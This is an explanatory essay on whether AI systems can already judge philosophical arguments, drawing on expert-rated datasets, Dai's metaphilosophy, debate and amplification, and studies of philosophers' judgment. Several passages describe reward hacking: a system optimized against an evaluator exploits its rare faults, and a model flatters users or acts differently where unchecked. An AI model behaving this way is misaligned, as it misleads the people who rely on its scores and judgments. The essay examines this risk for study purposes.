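# Can AI systems already evaluate philosophical arguments, and what would convince a skeptic?

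## What it means for an AI system to evaluate a philosophical argument

An AI system evaluates a philosophical argument when it judges how good the argument is, on a question that no proof or experiment can settle, such as whether people have free will. Teachers and journal referees make similar judgments when they mark essays and review papers. In the past two years, researchers have collected arguments with expert scores, measured how closely language models reproduce those scores, and trained models to reproduce them better. Some researchers think present methods are already enough to build a system whose judgments deserve trust. Others reply that nobody could find out whether such a system worked, because philosophy has no agreed method of checking answers.

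*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "conceptual reasoning" for thinking about questions where evidence is scarce and nobody has a practical way to verify an answer, so one must rely on argument. By contrast, whether a given chemical causes cancer is a verifiable question, even if nobody has run the study yet. Most of the team works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they are interested in conceptual reasoning because many decisions about how to govern and control advanced AI require it.

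### Judging an argument without settling the question

An evaluator is a system that takes an argument and returns a judgment of its quality, as a score, a ranking or a written assessment. It usually reads two texts, a position that defends a claim and a critique that argues against the position, and judges the critique.

This arrangement avoids the problem that nobody can grade an AI system's answer to "Is utilitarianism true?" because nobody knows the correct answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially when the surrounding discussion is in view. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that the theory fails when the amounts of happiness at stake are infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice has left open whether her claim covers infinite cases,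 but nearly irrelevant if she has limited it to finite ones. A reader can work this out without any view on whether utilitarianism is right, by comparing the two texts to see which claim Bob attacks, how much of Alice's position depends on that claim, and whether his reasons count against it.

Cooper and colleagues admit that their starting claim is hard to justify theoretically. They appeal instead to philosophical practice, where few of the big debates have ever ended, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments. They also report that their raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. This shows that people can judge a critique's strength separately from its conclusion, but it is little evidence of how often they do, because the example is a single critique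 and the raters were colleagues who had spent hours discussing their scores.

The separation also has a limit, acknowledged in the same paper. Some critiques only deny a controversial premise, while others tell a story and rely on the reader sharing an intuition. Scoring either kind means at least partly taking a side in the dispute.

### One position, two critiques

One position is that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she has justification for believing it. Here "if and only if" means that all three conditions are required for knowledge and that meeting all three is enough.

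In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued against the claim that justified true belief is enough for knowledge. He made two assumptions before presenting two stories. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one claim, correctly deduces another from it, and accepts the second claim because of that deduction, they are justified in believing the second claim too.

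In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but it is not knowledge, because the coins that make it true are in his own pocket and he has never counted them.

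In the other story, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a ride in one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and validly infers from his belief about the Ford that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact, Jones is driving a rented car and owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Again Smith has a justified true belief that isn't knowledge.

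Now a second critique of the same position:

> Justification is never complete. Our senses mislead us, our memories fade, and every reason we give rests on a further reason we have not examined. Since nobody is ever fully justified, nobody knows anything, and the definition fails.

It reads well. It is also close to worthless as an objection to this position, and a good evaluator should score it that way.

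An expert rating is a score that a person trained in the field gives a critique, following written criteria. Cooper and colleagues use seven criteria, each scored from 0 to 1. The table shows how they apply to the two critiques, using illustrative scores that do not come from any rater.

| Criterion | What it measures | Gettier's cases | "Nobody is fully justified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false | 1 | Near 0 |
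| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks | Close to 1 | Debatable, but with so little centrality it hardly matters |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique asserts is true | Close to 1 | Depends partly on the rater's view of scepticism |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down the meaning | 1 | Fairly high |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing | 0 | 0 |
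| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one problem | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | Close to 1 | Near 0 |

Gettier's critique is central because the definition fails without the claim he attacks. As for strength, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* notes that the parties to this debate tend to agree that a definition of knowledge must hold in every possible case. One possible counterexample is therefore enough, even though Smith never existed. A defender can still reject one of the two assumptions or insist that Smith does know. She can also add a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a false step, since in both stories Smith reasons from something false. Under the rubric, raters take a little off a critique's strength when a minor and obvious change to the position would escape it, so a rater who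 thought the fourth condition fully repaired the definition might give a strength score below 1. The encyclopedia also reports that no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, which suggests the repair is not so minor. A good written assessment would mention all these points.

The other critique fails whether or not scepticism is true. The position defines knowledge but leaves open how much of it anyone has. If nobody ever had justification, the definition would imply that nobody knows anything, which is the critique's own conclusion. Worse, the step from "nobody is justified" to "nobody knows" only works if knowledge requires justification, which is part of the definition under attack. The critique also adds the word "fully", although the position requires only justification, not certainty. It could become a real objection if it included the premise that people plainly do know things,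 because the definition would then have an absurd consequence. But the text never states that premise, and under the rubric raters must assess the text as written.

So an evaluator can rank these two critiques correctly without a theory of knowledge or an answer to the sceptic. Philosophers have not agreed on either. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 philosophers 100 questions. The listed answers on the analysis of knowledge still included "justified true belief", along with "other analysis" and "no analysis".

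Gettier's argument in the example works only if the reader agrees that Smith does not know, and that judgment is hard to check. Gettier's reason is that the belief is true because of coins Smith has never counted, but he calls the judgment clear rather than proving it. An evaluator has to share that judgment or at least predict it. Nearly everything else in the critique only requires following deductions.

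The example is also too famous to be a good test. Gettier's paper probably appears many times in a language model's training text, so the model could score well from memory. A serious test needs items kept out of training, such as a new story with the same structure, or one that looks like a Gettier case but isn't.

### Where evaluation sits in philosophical work

Judging arguments is only part of what philosophers do. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed, and Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk and philosophy, offers a simple model of such reasoning in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. He divides it into three activities:

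- A: proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments;
- B: evaluating the ones that already exist;
- C: updating, in the light of past arguments, some hidden state that changes how one does A and B.

In the running example, Gettier did A when he thought of the coins and the Ford. His readers did B when they judged that the stories refute the definition. C is harder to observe because it leaves few traces. When a philosopher who has absorbed Gettier's paper reads another definition of knowledge, she looks for lucky coincidences before anyone mentions them, and perhaps she trusts short definitions less. She might not be able to write down what changed.

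C also took place before 1963. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh 2025) traces the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge to British discussions of the 1940s and 1950s, although Gettier's 1963 paper usually gets the credit for starting it. If this is right, Gettier's two cases could count as a refutation partly because his readers had already learned to expect a definition to give necessary and sufficient conditions. The standards that B applies have changed before and can change again.

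The dispute about AI evaluators is about B. Dai is tempted to think that machine learning could approximate B without too much trouble, but he doubts that one can safely leave out the other two.

### Three methods

A learned evaluator is a model that rates critiques. In the simplest version, researchers give an existing model the position, the critique and the rubric and ask it for scores, as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) does with the seven criteria above. In the other version, they train the model on expert ratings to bring its scores closer to the experts'.

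Debate is a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, decides which wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a judge who would have missed the flaw in the sceptical critique can recognise it once the opposing debater points it out.

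Amplification answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, which copies of a weaker judge answer separately. "Does Gettier refute the definition?" might become "does Smith's conclusion follow from his evidence?", "is the conclusion true in the story?" and "does Smith know it?". *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) adds a training loop in which a model learns to give the combined answer directly and then answers the smaller questions that harder ones are split into.

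### What "already feasible" can mean

People who say AI systems can already evaluate philosophy may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

The weakest claim is that a system's ratings of held-out critiques come close to those of experts. This is straightforward to measure. For the dataset of Cooper and colleagues, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Rating every critique 0.2 too high does not lower the correlation. Inter-rater agreement, which is how similar people's ratings are when they rate the same arguments independently, is never perfect, so human scores contain noise that no system could predict. The highest score a perfect evaluator could reach on such a test is its ceiling, which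 Cooper and colleagues put at roughly 85 for their dataset.

A stronger claim is that the evaluator stays reliable under optimization pressure, when someone uses it to train or select other systems. Training or selecting outputs to score well also favors outputs that score well because of the evaluator's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

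Matching experts on a test does not settle this, because the test can miss a rare fault that another system could exploit. Suppose an evaluator gives top marks to one weak critique in a thousand, at random, and is otherwise excellent. A test with 300 weak critiques will miss the fault about three times out of four. Now let another system write 5,000 weak critiques and keep whichever scores highest. The chance that at least one triggers the fault is above 99 percent, and the system will keep one that does. Training the writing system on the evaluator's scores is worse than selection, because it shifts the system towards whatever sort of text triggers the fault. If the evaluator overrates confident prose, the system will produce many critiques like the one about full justification. Gaining a high score by exploiting a fault in the evaluator, without doing the task well, is called reward hacking.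 *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes an evaluator trained on expert ratings, expects reward hacking to be a major challenge once anyone optimizes against that evaluator.

**Being trustworthy beyond expert checking.** The strongest claim is that people can rely on the system's judgment where experts cannot tell whether it is right. The difficult cases are arguments too long for anyone to follow, or arguments with a flaw that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, is "too subtle for the human to detect". A new argument can still be easy for experts to check. Gettier's argument was new in 1963, and he names two philosophers, Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, who had recently defended definitions of knowledge close to the one he attacked. An evaluator trained on the ratings of such people might or might not have judged his argument correctly, but they could have checked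 its verdict by reading his three-page paper.

On verifiable questions, an evaluator that makes mistakes will sooner or later endorse a prediction that fails or a proof that does not compile. No comparable event exposes a mistaken evaluation of a philosophical argument. Anyone who makes the strongest claim therefore has to extrapolate from cases experts can check to cases they cannot, and give some reason to think that whatever makes the system right in the first kind of case still works in the second.

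## Theoretical arguments that current methods suffice, and that they do not

Wei Dai doubts that anyone can give such a reason until people understand what philosophical reasoning is. He made this argument in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* in February 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. More hopeful writers mostly don't rebut it. They offer separate reasons, some much better than others, to expect AI systems to be good at philosophy.

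### A machine that may revise its answer forever

Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. It seems to work on almost any subject, but very slowly. A proof ends a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing gaps, but Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument would settle every philosophical question.

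He compares this to a General Turing Machine, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem by printing the answer and stopping. A General Turing Machine can edit what it has printed, and it may run forever. It solves the problem if it makes only finitely many edits and ends up with the correct answer, even if nobody can work out when the last edit will happen.

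For example, a machine could predict whether a computer program will ever stop running by printing "never stops", running the program, and changing its answer to "stops" if the program stops. Its final answer would be right for every program, which Alan Turing proved no ordinary machine can achieve. But someone who reads "never stops" can't tell whether the machine will later change its answer.

Dai thinks philosophers are in this person's position. They keep changing their minds as new arguments appear, and they never know whether they have reached the final answer.

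Suppose people depend on such a machine and want to copy it. If they can't work out how it operates, they could train a model on its observable behavior, including any working notes they can read. Dai sees two problems with this. Part of the machine's internal state may be invisible, which could make imitation very hard or impossible. And without knowing how the original works, people have no good way to tell whether the copy will converge to the same answers.

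The program-predicting machine illustrates the second problem. Suppose the training records cover only the first million steps of each run. A model could learn to answer "stops" for programs that stop within a million steps and "never stops" for all others. It would match every record but be wrong about every program that stops later. More records of the same length would not expose the mistake, but reading the original machine's instructions would. For Dai, solving metaphilosophy would be like people becoming able to read those instructions.

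One weakness of the analogy is that a General Turing Machine solves a problem only if its output eventually settles, and nobody knows whether human philosophy would settle, even with unlimited time. If it wouldn't, there is no final answer that a copy could fail to reach.

Human students also pose a problem for Dai. They learn philosophy from their teachers' observable behavior, such as books, seminars and comments in the margin, with no access to the teachers' hidden state. Yet people trust the next generation of philosophers about as much as the last one. Dai could answer that students have the same kind of brain as their teachers, so they already have most of the hidden machinery. That seems partly right, but it doesn't settle how much of the machinery a language model lacks.

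Dai's argument is about what a system would conclude after much more thought. Scoring one critique of one position is a much smaller task, and an evaluator could match expert ratings even if Dai is entirely right.

### Searching for the arguments that score best

Dai himself says something similar. In his model, machine learning might approximate the evaluation of arguments (B) without much trouble, and a standard optimization algorithm could then search for the arguments that the approximation scores highest. He gives this plan "some chance" of working out well, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident in it.

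Dai describes the model in words, but notation helps show what the plan leaves out. Let s be the philosophers' hidden state at a given time. They draw a new argument x from a distribution A(x | s), judge it with B(x | s), and move to a new state s′ = C(s, x). The plan trains an evaluator B̂ to imitate B at today's state, s₀, and returns the x with the highest B̂(x | s₀).

The search could exploit any mistakes in B̂, and Dai mentions precautions against that. But even if B̂ were a perfect copy of B at s₀, the search would draw on a different supply of arguments. Human judgment has a track record only on arguments that humans came up with, usually in reply to other humans. An algorithm that searches every possible text for the one philosophers would rate highest may return something unlike anything they have judged before, and their rating of it could be unreliable.

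The state also stays at s₀. Logical positivism, the view that a statement has meaning only if experience can verify it or it is true by definition, once had serious philosophers among its supporters. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog lists it among the views that philosophers today plausibly know to be false. (The essay is a guest post for Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.) An evaluator trained on positivists' ratings in 1935 would have marked down most of metaphysics as meaningless. A search for arguments that it rated highly would have produced increasingly polished positivism, and nothing in the procedure would have corrected its ratings.

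Dai doubted that machine learning could capture A or C. He thought there were too few examples of people producing new philosophical arguments, and C depends on a state nobody can observe. His pessimism about A now looks too strong. Language models write objections to philosophical positions on request, and Bentham's Bulldog rates their answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates and somewhat below those of doctoral students. That is one reader's impression, but the comparison would not have made sense in 2019. As for C, developers can retrain an evaluator on new arguments and ratings, so its standards need not stay fixed. That leaves the earlier question about copies, which is whether those standards would change as philosophers' standards would have.

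### Checking models against people and against each other

A commenter under Dai's post suggests a way to gain confidence in models of philosophical reasoning without first understanding philosophy. Researchers would build better and better models and check their results against held-out human reasoning and against one another. There would be grounds for trust if the models kept agreeing as they improved and also agreed with people reasoning in protected conditions. Their answers could differ, as long as each model rated the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous. The commenter admits that this optimism is "not well justified and possibly motivated".

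Dai replies that researchers could easily miss an error because they didn't know to test for it. The models could fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody has yet realised exist. He accepts that the proposal could turn out well but considers it much riskier than two alternatives. One is to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics and science. The other is to put the best AI researchers and philosophers somewhere safe and productive and let them think without time pressure.

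His reply has some historical support. A test assembled in 1960 from published criticisms of definitions of knowledge would have contained few, if any, cases like Smith's coins, so an evaluator that overlooked lucky coincidences could have passed it. Dai still seems worried about this kind of problem. Forethought's 2026 interview with him covered "illegible problems", crucially important issues that almost nobody has noticed.

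Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share sources of error. Suppose five evaluators each misjudge one argument in ten. If their errors are independent, all five misjudge only one argument in 100,000. But if half of each evaluator's errors come from a source they all share, all five are wrong together on at least one argument in twenty. Today's language models learn from much the same text, and researchers would probably tune them on the same expert ratings. Comparing the models with held-out human reasoning won't reveal the shared errors if they come from a mistake that humans also make.

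But Dai's reply also counts against human philosophers, who can fail on a kind of problem that nobody has recognised. So the question is whether a model is more likely than a person to fail on unfamiliar kinds of problem, which researchers can partly test. They could keep a whole branch of philosophy, such as population ethics, out of an evaluator's training and see how much its judgments deteriorate there compared with those of good philosophers who are new to the branch. An evaluator that still judged well on several unseen branches would deserve more trust on the next one. The test is limited because language models have already read about every established branch, and researchers can only hold out the branches they know about.

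### Is judging easier than producing?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is easier to know that Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the last century, is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. Similarly, many people can see that a chess game is brilliant without being able to play like that. If so, philosophers can supervise systems somewhat better than themselves, and perhaps those systems can supervise the next ones. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, relied on the same difference between producing and evaluating work in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). He wants developers to draw on the best human judges of philosophical reasoning even where no human could have produced the reasoning.

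Mathematics shows why such a gap can exist. Finding a proof may take years, but once somebody has written it out in full, checking it means going through it step by step. A philosophical argument has no equivalent of the written-out proof. It succeeds only if every objection has a good reply, each reply survives every further objection, and so on, perhaps without end. Similarly, to confirm that a chess move is best, a player has to consider every answer to it, and then her own answers to those, which is about as much work as finding the move.

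How much easier it is to judge philosophy than to produce it depends on the task. One good objection is enough to defeat an argument, and recognising an objection that someone else has found can be very easy. Gettier's readers needed only a few minutes to see the point of a case they had not thought of themselves. Confirming that an argument has no serious flaw is much harder, because the judge has to come up with the possible flaws, which is itself producing philosophy. An evaluator that scores short critiques of a single point therefore has the easier kind of task, although to rate a critique's strength it may have to invent the small change to the position that would escape the critique.

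The Parfit example also mixes skill with truth. A reader can see that Parfit is careful, original and quick to spot objections, but his conclusions could still be false. Bentham's Bulldog wants evaluators to grade the skill and mostly ignore the conclusion, but concedes that this may not lead to the truth. The ideal Kantian may be no better or worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, in which case systems selected for skill alone could end up Kantian or utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the gap might close at some level of competence, but would find an abrupt end surprising. According to Forethought's notes on a 2026 episode of its podcast, the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. The episode also discusses whether people could tell that an AI system was superhuman at philosophy.

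### Does philosophical ability come with general ability?

Natural selection did not select for skill at philosophy. Solving Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes when someone has already predicted the choice, did not help our ancestors reproduce. Selection produced a general ability to reason, and philosophical ability came with it. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could acquire philosophical ability in the same way, and more easily, because developers are deliberately trying to build systems that think clearly.

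The analogy supports the claim that philosophical ability can arise without anyone training for it, but, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, it doesn't show that a different process will produce the same ability. Reasoning may only make a thinker's beliefs more consistent, so a system that starts from bad intuitions could become fully coherent and still be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that either outcome is possible.

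Carlsmith is more confident that the ability will arrive, since an AI system that is better than humans at everything is by definition better at philosophy. But this does not establish how good earlier systems will be at it. He points out that the timing matters because people will want help from less advanced systems, and making those systems good at philosophy might require specialised data and effort.

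AI abilities have so far developed unevenly. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that where progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting existing software, finding security holes or making code faster, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth and an understanding of adversaries.

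This pattern fits the view that training works best where a computer can score the result, and few subjects are harder to score that way than philosophy. But it supports Dai only indirectly. METR tested agents that had to act, whereas an evaluator only has to judge a text. Strategic judgment about adversaries may also have little to do with noticing that a critique attacks a claim nobody made. And the findings describe the agents of early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced.

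Dai expected a gap of this kind. He had published *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* shortly before the post on metaphilosophy, and in the discussion below it he gives two reasons. Customers pay more for technical ability, so developers may neglect philosophical ability. AI also may not help much in catching up, because solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, systems that share their weakness won't contribute much either.

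A commenter there guesses the opposite, that AI may have more room to improve on humans in philosophy than in engineering. Animals can use some technology but do no philosophy, which suggests that humans are only just capable of it. The commenter calls these intuitions extremely fragile, which seems fair. Their better point is that humans are already better at technology than at philosophy, so the gap is an argument against using AI for philosophy only if AI makes it grow faster. Dai answers that it will. He says the most obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning is the risky copying plan and nobody has proposed a better one, so people must accept either the extra risk or the growing gap. Seven years later, he was still discussing with Forethought whether AI systems' wisdom must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science, and whether people need to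 solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI with crucial questions about the long-run future.

### Whether philosophy works like science

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, summarises his view and considers its implications for AI. Williamson thinks philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that theoretical physics might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. In his view, philosophers study knowledge itself, much as ornithologists study birds and not the word "bird", and they make progress through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre.

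The post argues that if this is right, AI systems that can use the methods of the sciences should also be able to use those of philosophy. And if progress comes in small steps, many copies of a system could work on separate subproblems at once. The post then quotes Dai, who wrote in 2023 that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. He also finds it suspicious that the same AI techniques should happen to suit both, since their methods look different on the surface. The post tentatively concludes that Dai is more likely to be correct.

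One commenter under the post supports Dai's side by arguing that science has been partly formalized by Solomonoff induction, and mathematics by logic and set theory, but philosophy has nothing remotely similar. The commenter asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand it so much less well. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that reproduces the data so far. It gives a program that is n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, then combines the programs' predictions according to their weights. Shorter programs get more weight, which captures scientists' preference for simple theories.

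The challenge identifies a real difference, but probably not the one that matters for building AI systems. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, AI developers don't train their models with it, and scientists did well for centuries before it existed. They didn't need a theory of science because experiments showed them when they were wrong. An explicit theory matters much more in a subject without such tests, since it might be the only way to find out whether a method works.

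Williamson's claim about methods is limited in a similar way. Physicists and philosophers may well both compare theories by simplicity and test them against imagined cases. But an AI developer also needs a way to score a model's attempts, and philosophy has no obvious equivalent to the measurements physics can use. Philosophy could therefore be an ordinary science in every respect Williamson cares about and still be exceptionally hard to train AI to do.

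His own recommendations would narrow the difference somewhat. *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), the abstract of a talk, reports that he wants philosophers to prefer precision to profundity and, where they can, to build formal models that make a range of testable predictions. It accepts this as one fruitful way to work but disputes parts of his account. Where philosophers follow the advice, an evaluator could check some of their claims by calculation. Moral intuitions about new cases would be among the last things to become checkable this way.

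AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* tries to supply the missing theory. It offers candidate definitions of philosophy and wisdom and a tentative formalization, in the hope that people could then judge whether an attempt at philosophy succeeded. Its author believes the lack of such definitions is the main obstacle to automating philosophy, which is close to Dai's diagnosis. But any definition of success in philosophy is itself a philosophical claim, so someone has to evaluate the arguments for it using existing methods.

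### Being able and being disposed

These replies all concern whether AI systems will be able to do philosophy. Carlsmith thinks it will be harder to get them to do it the way people would want. He distinguishes capability (being good at the sort of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection) from disposition (actually doing that sort of philosophy). A superintelligent system would know how humans would extend their ethics to a new case, but it could ignore that knowledge.

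The distinction applies to evaluators. A language model may be able to predict how a careful philosopher would judge a critique and still return a different judgment, for example because its training rewarded agreeing with the user. A low score on a test could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that nobody has elicited it. A high score is also ambiguous, because the model may behave differently where it has no expert ratings to match.

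Carlsmith writes "human-like" because he suspects that some philosophical questions, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, have no objectively correct answer. There may be several ways of extending existing moral practice to this case, none of them privileged, and people may still care which one an AI system follows. If he is right, an evaluator of moral arguments can only track how certain people would judge after reflection, and different people might reach different conclusions. Dai's worry about copies would still partly apply, because even if human philosophy has no final answer to converge on, a copy whose views diverge could reach conclusions that people would reject.

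Carlsmith also concedes that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate, even compared with other work that relies on argument. People can't check a long-range forecast today, but they can grade the same forecaster on short-range or old questions. Philosophers, and above all moral philosophers, never get this kind of feedback. They can see that a consensus has formed, but not whether it is right.

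Carlsmith disagrees with Dai about how much people need to know in advance. Dai wants metaphilosophy solved, or at least much better understood, before people rely on AI for philosophy. Carlsmith thinks people only have to take the next few steps well. They could first build systems that follow instructions and don't turn against them, which mostly requires no subtle philosophy, since people can classify killing everyone as undesirable without a theory of ethics. Those systems could then help with the harder questions. Dai's point that AI may be little help with metaphilosophy is a direct objection to this order of work. The disagreement partly depends on whether people can recover from early mistakes, and Carlsmith says they might not recover from mistakes about what counts as manipulation. AI systems will soon have to make that judgment, often in situations too complex to explain to the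 person affected, and the way a system explains the situation may itself determine the answer it gets.

Neither Carlsmith nor Bentham's Bulldog claims that anyone could build a trustworthy philosophical evaluator today. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60 percent odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but declines to say when. Carlsmith makes a stronger claim about the present, concluding in January 2026 that "we're in a position, now, to make real progress". He lists things to work on, such as collecting excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, getting the best human judges to evaluate it, and studying how models extend their concepts to new cases.

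## How far human experts agree about philosophical arguments

Carlsmith's proposal to have the best human judges evaluate philosophical reasoning only helps if those judges are reasonably consistent with one another. If two philosophers read the same critique and one scores it 0.9 and the other 0.3, no AI system can match both. Researchers studying philosophers' judgment have mostly asked for their conclusions or their reactions to invented cases, rather than their ratings of a single argument. Journals ask them whether to publish whole papers.

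### Conclusions and reactions to cases

Philosophers often disagree about conclusions. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) reported that about 59 percent of respondents to their 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people could have free will even if earlier causes determined everything they did. About 19 percent thought that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism, and 11 percent thought there is no free will. On Newcomb's problem, 39 percent would take both boxes and 31 percent would take one, so two respondents picked at random would both favor two boxes, or both favor one, about a quarter of the time.

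These figures measure disagreement over conclusions, so they are poor evidence of how philosophers rate arguments, except when a critique relies on a contested premise. For example, a critique that assumes one should take both boxes will probably look stronger to the 39 percent who agree.

The survey also doesn't show how reliable an individual's judgment is. Bourget and Chalmers used it to study how views had changed since their 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, but a philosopher who gives a new answer after eleven years may have read a better argument. To find unreliability, researchers have to change something that clearly shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes.

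Schwitzgebel and Cushman have twice tested whether the order of moral scenarios affects philosophers' judgments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they varied the order in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups read the scenarios. The order affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is more worrying, because one might expect a philosopher's views on principles to be settled even if her reactions to cases fluctuate.

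Their second study used two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing one person into the trolley's path. People are more likely to judge the two acts alike if they read Push first. *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (2014), Schwitzgebel's blog post on the study, describes the participants as hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group with graduate degrees in other fields.

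The same participants answered questions modelled on a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the standard version, a disease threatens 600 people, and some readers choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Others get the same options described as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

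*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2015) reports that philosophers were as susceptible as other academics to the order and framing of cases. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they had a stable opinion or were experts on the issues.

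These results count against the expertise defence. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, its defenders had argued that experiments on laypeople show nothing about trained philosophers. Tobia et al. also tested the defence by varying whether a moral story was about the reader or someone else. They found that philosophers' intuitions sometimes differ from other people's, but saw no sign that philosophers' intuitions are more reliable.

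Participants in all these experiments gave verdicts on cases. They didn't have to judge whether a critique attacks a claim its target makes, or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Researchers also chose scenarios already known to mislead laypeople, so the results probably overstate how unstable philosophers' judgments usually are. But a critique like Gettier's relies on the reader's verdict on a case, and a strength score for a critique built on the trolley problem could easily depend on what the rater read just before it.

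If each rater reads the items in a different random order, order effects act as noise and mostly average out. If every rater reads them in the same order, the effects push all the raters' scores for a given item in the same direction. The raters then agree more closely even though their ratings are worse.

### Referees at philosophy journals

Referees come closer to rating arguments, and the philosophy journal Ergo has published some data about them. Daily Nous' *Does Referee Gender Make a Difference?* (2017) describes an analysis by Jonathan Weisberg, then one of Ergo's managing editors. Women recommended rejection or major revision somewhat more often than men, but the difference was not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9 percent of the time, and the usual threshold is 5 percent. When the four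 possible recommendations were kept separate, the p-value was 0.31. This comparison measures how severe referees are on average, not whether they agree, since two referees could each reject half of all papers without ever rejecting the same one.

Even when two referees give the same verdict, they may mean different things by it. *How to Read Rejection*, an editor's account from the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, describes papers for which both referees tick "minor revision" but explain in their comments that they merely found no major flaw. They don't think the paper is especially insightful, and the editors may well reject it. The verdict also depends on journal policy. Ergo abolished "major revisions" in 2024, according to Daily Nous' *Ergo Eliminates “Major Revisions” Option for Editors and Referees* (2024), so it now rejects very promising papers that need a lot of work.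 A referee could therefore have the same opinion of a paper's central argument as before the change but give a different recommendation.

Referees could assess how cogent a paper's central arguments are separately from how important the paper is. Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023) presents a list of questions for doing this. Referees would also predict whether most other experts would share their verdict on the arguments. The philosopher who proposed the list thinks reports in philosophy tend to give too much weight to verdicts that are often idiosyncratic. Answers to the listed questions would be much better evidence about argument quality than a recommendation to accept or reject.

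Reviewing procedures can also distort the agreement figures. According to Ergo's *Peer Review Policy*, editors send out only about a third of submissions, and one negative report can end the review. To see why the second rule matters, one needs Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement on verdicts. Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research papers, gives the formula as:

κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

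Here p_a is how often two raters agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

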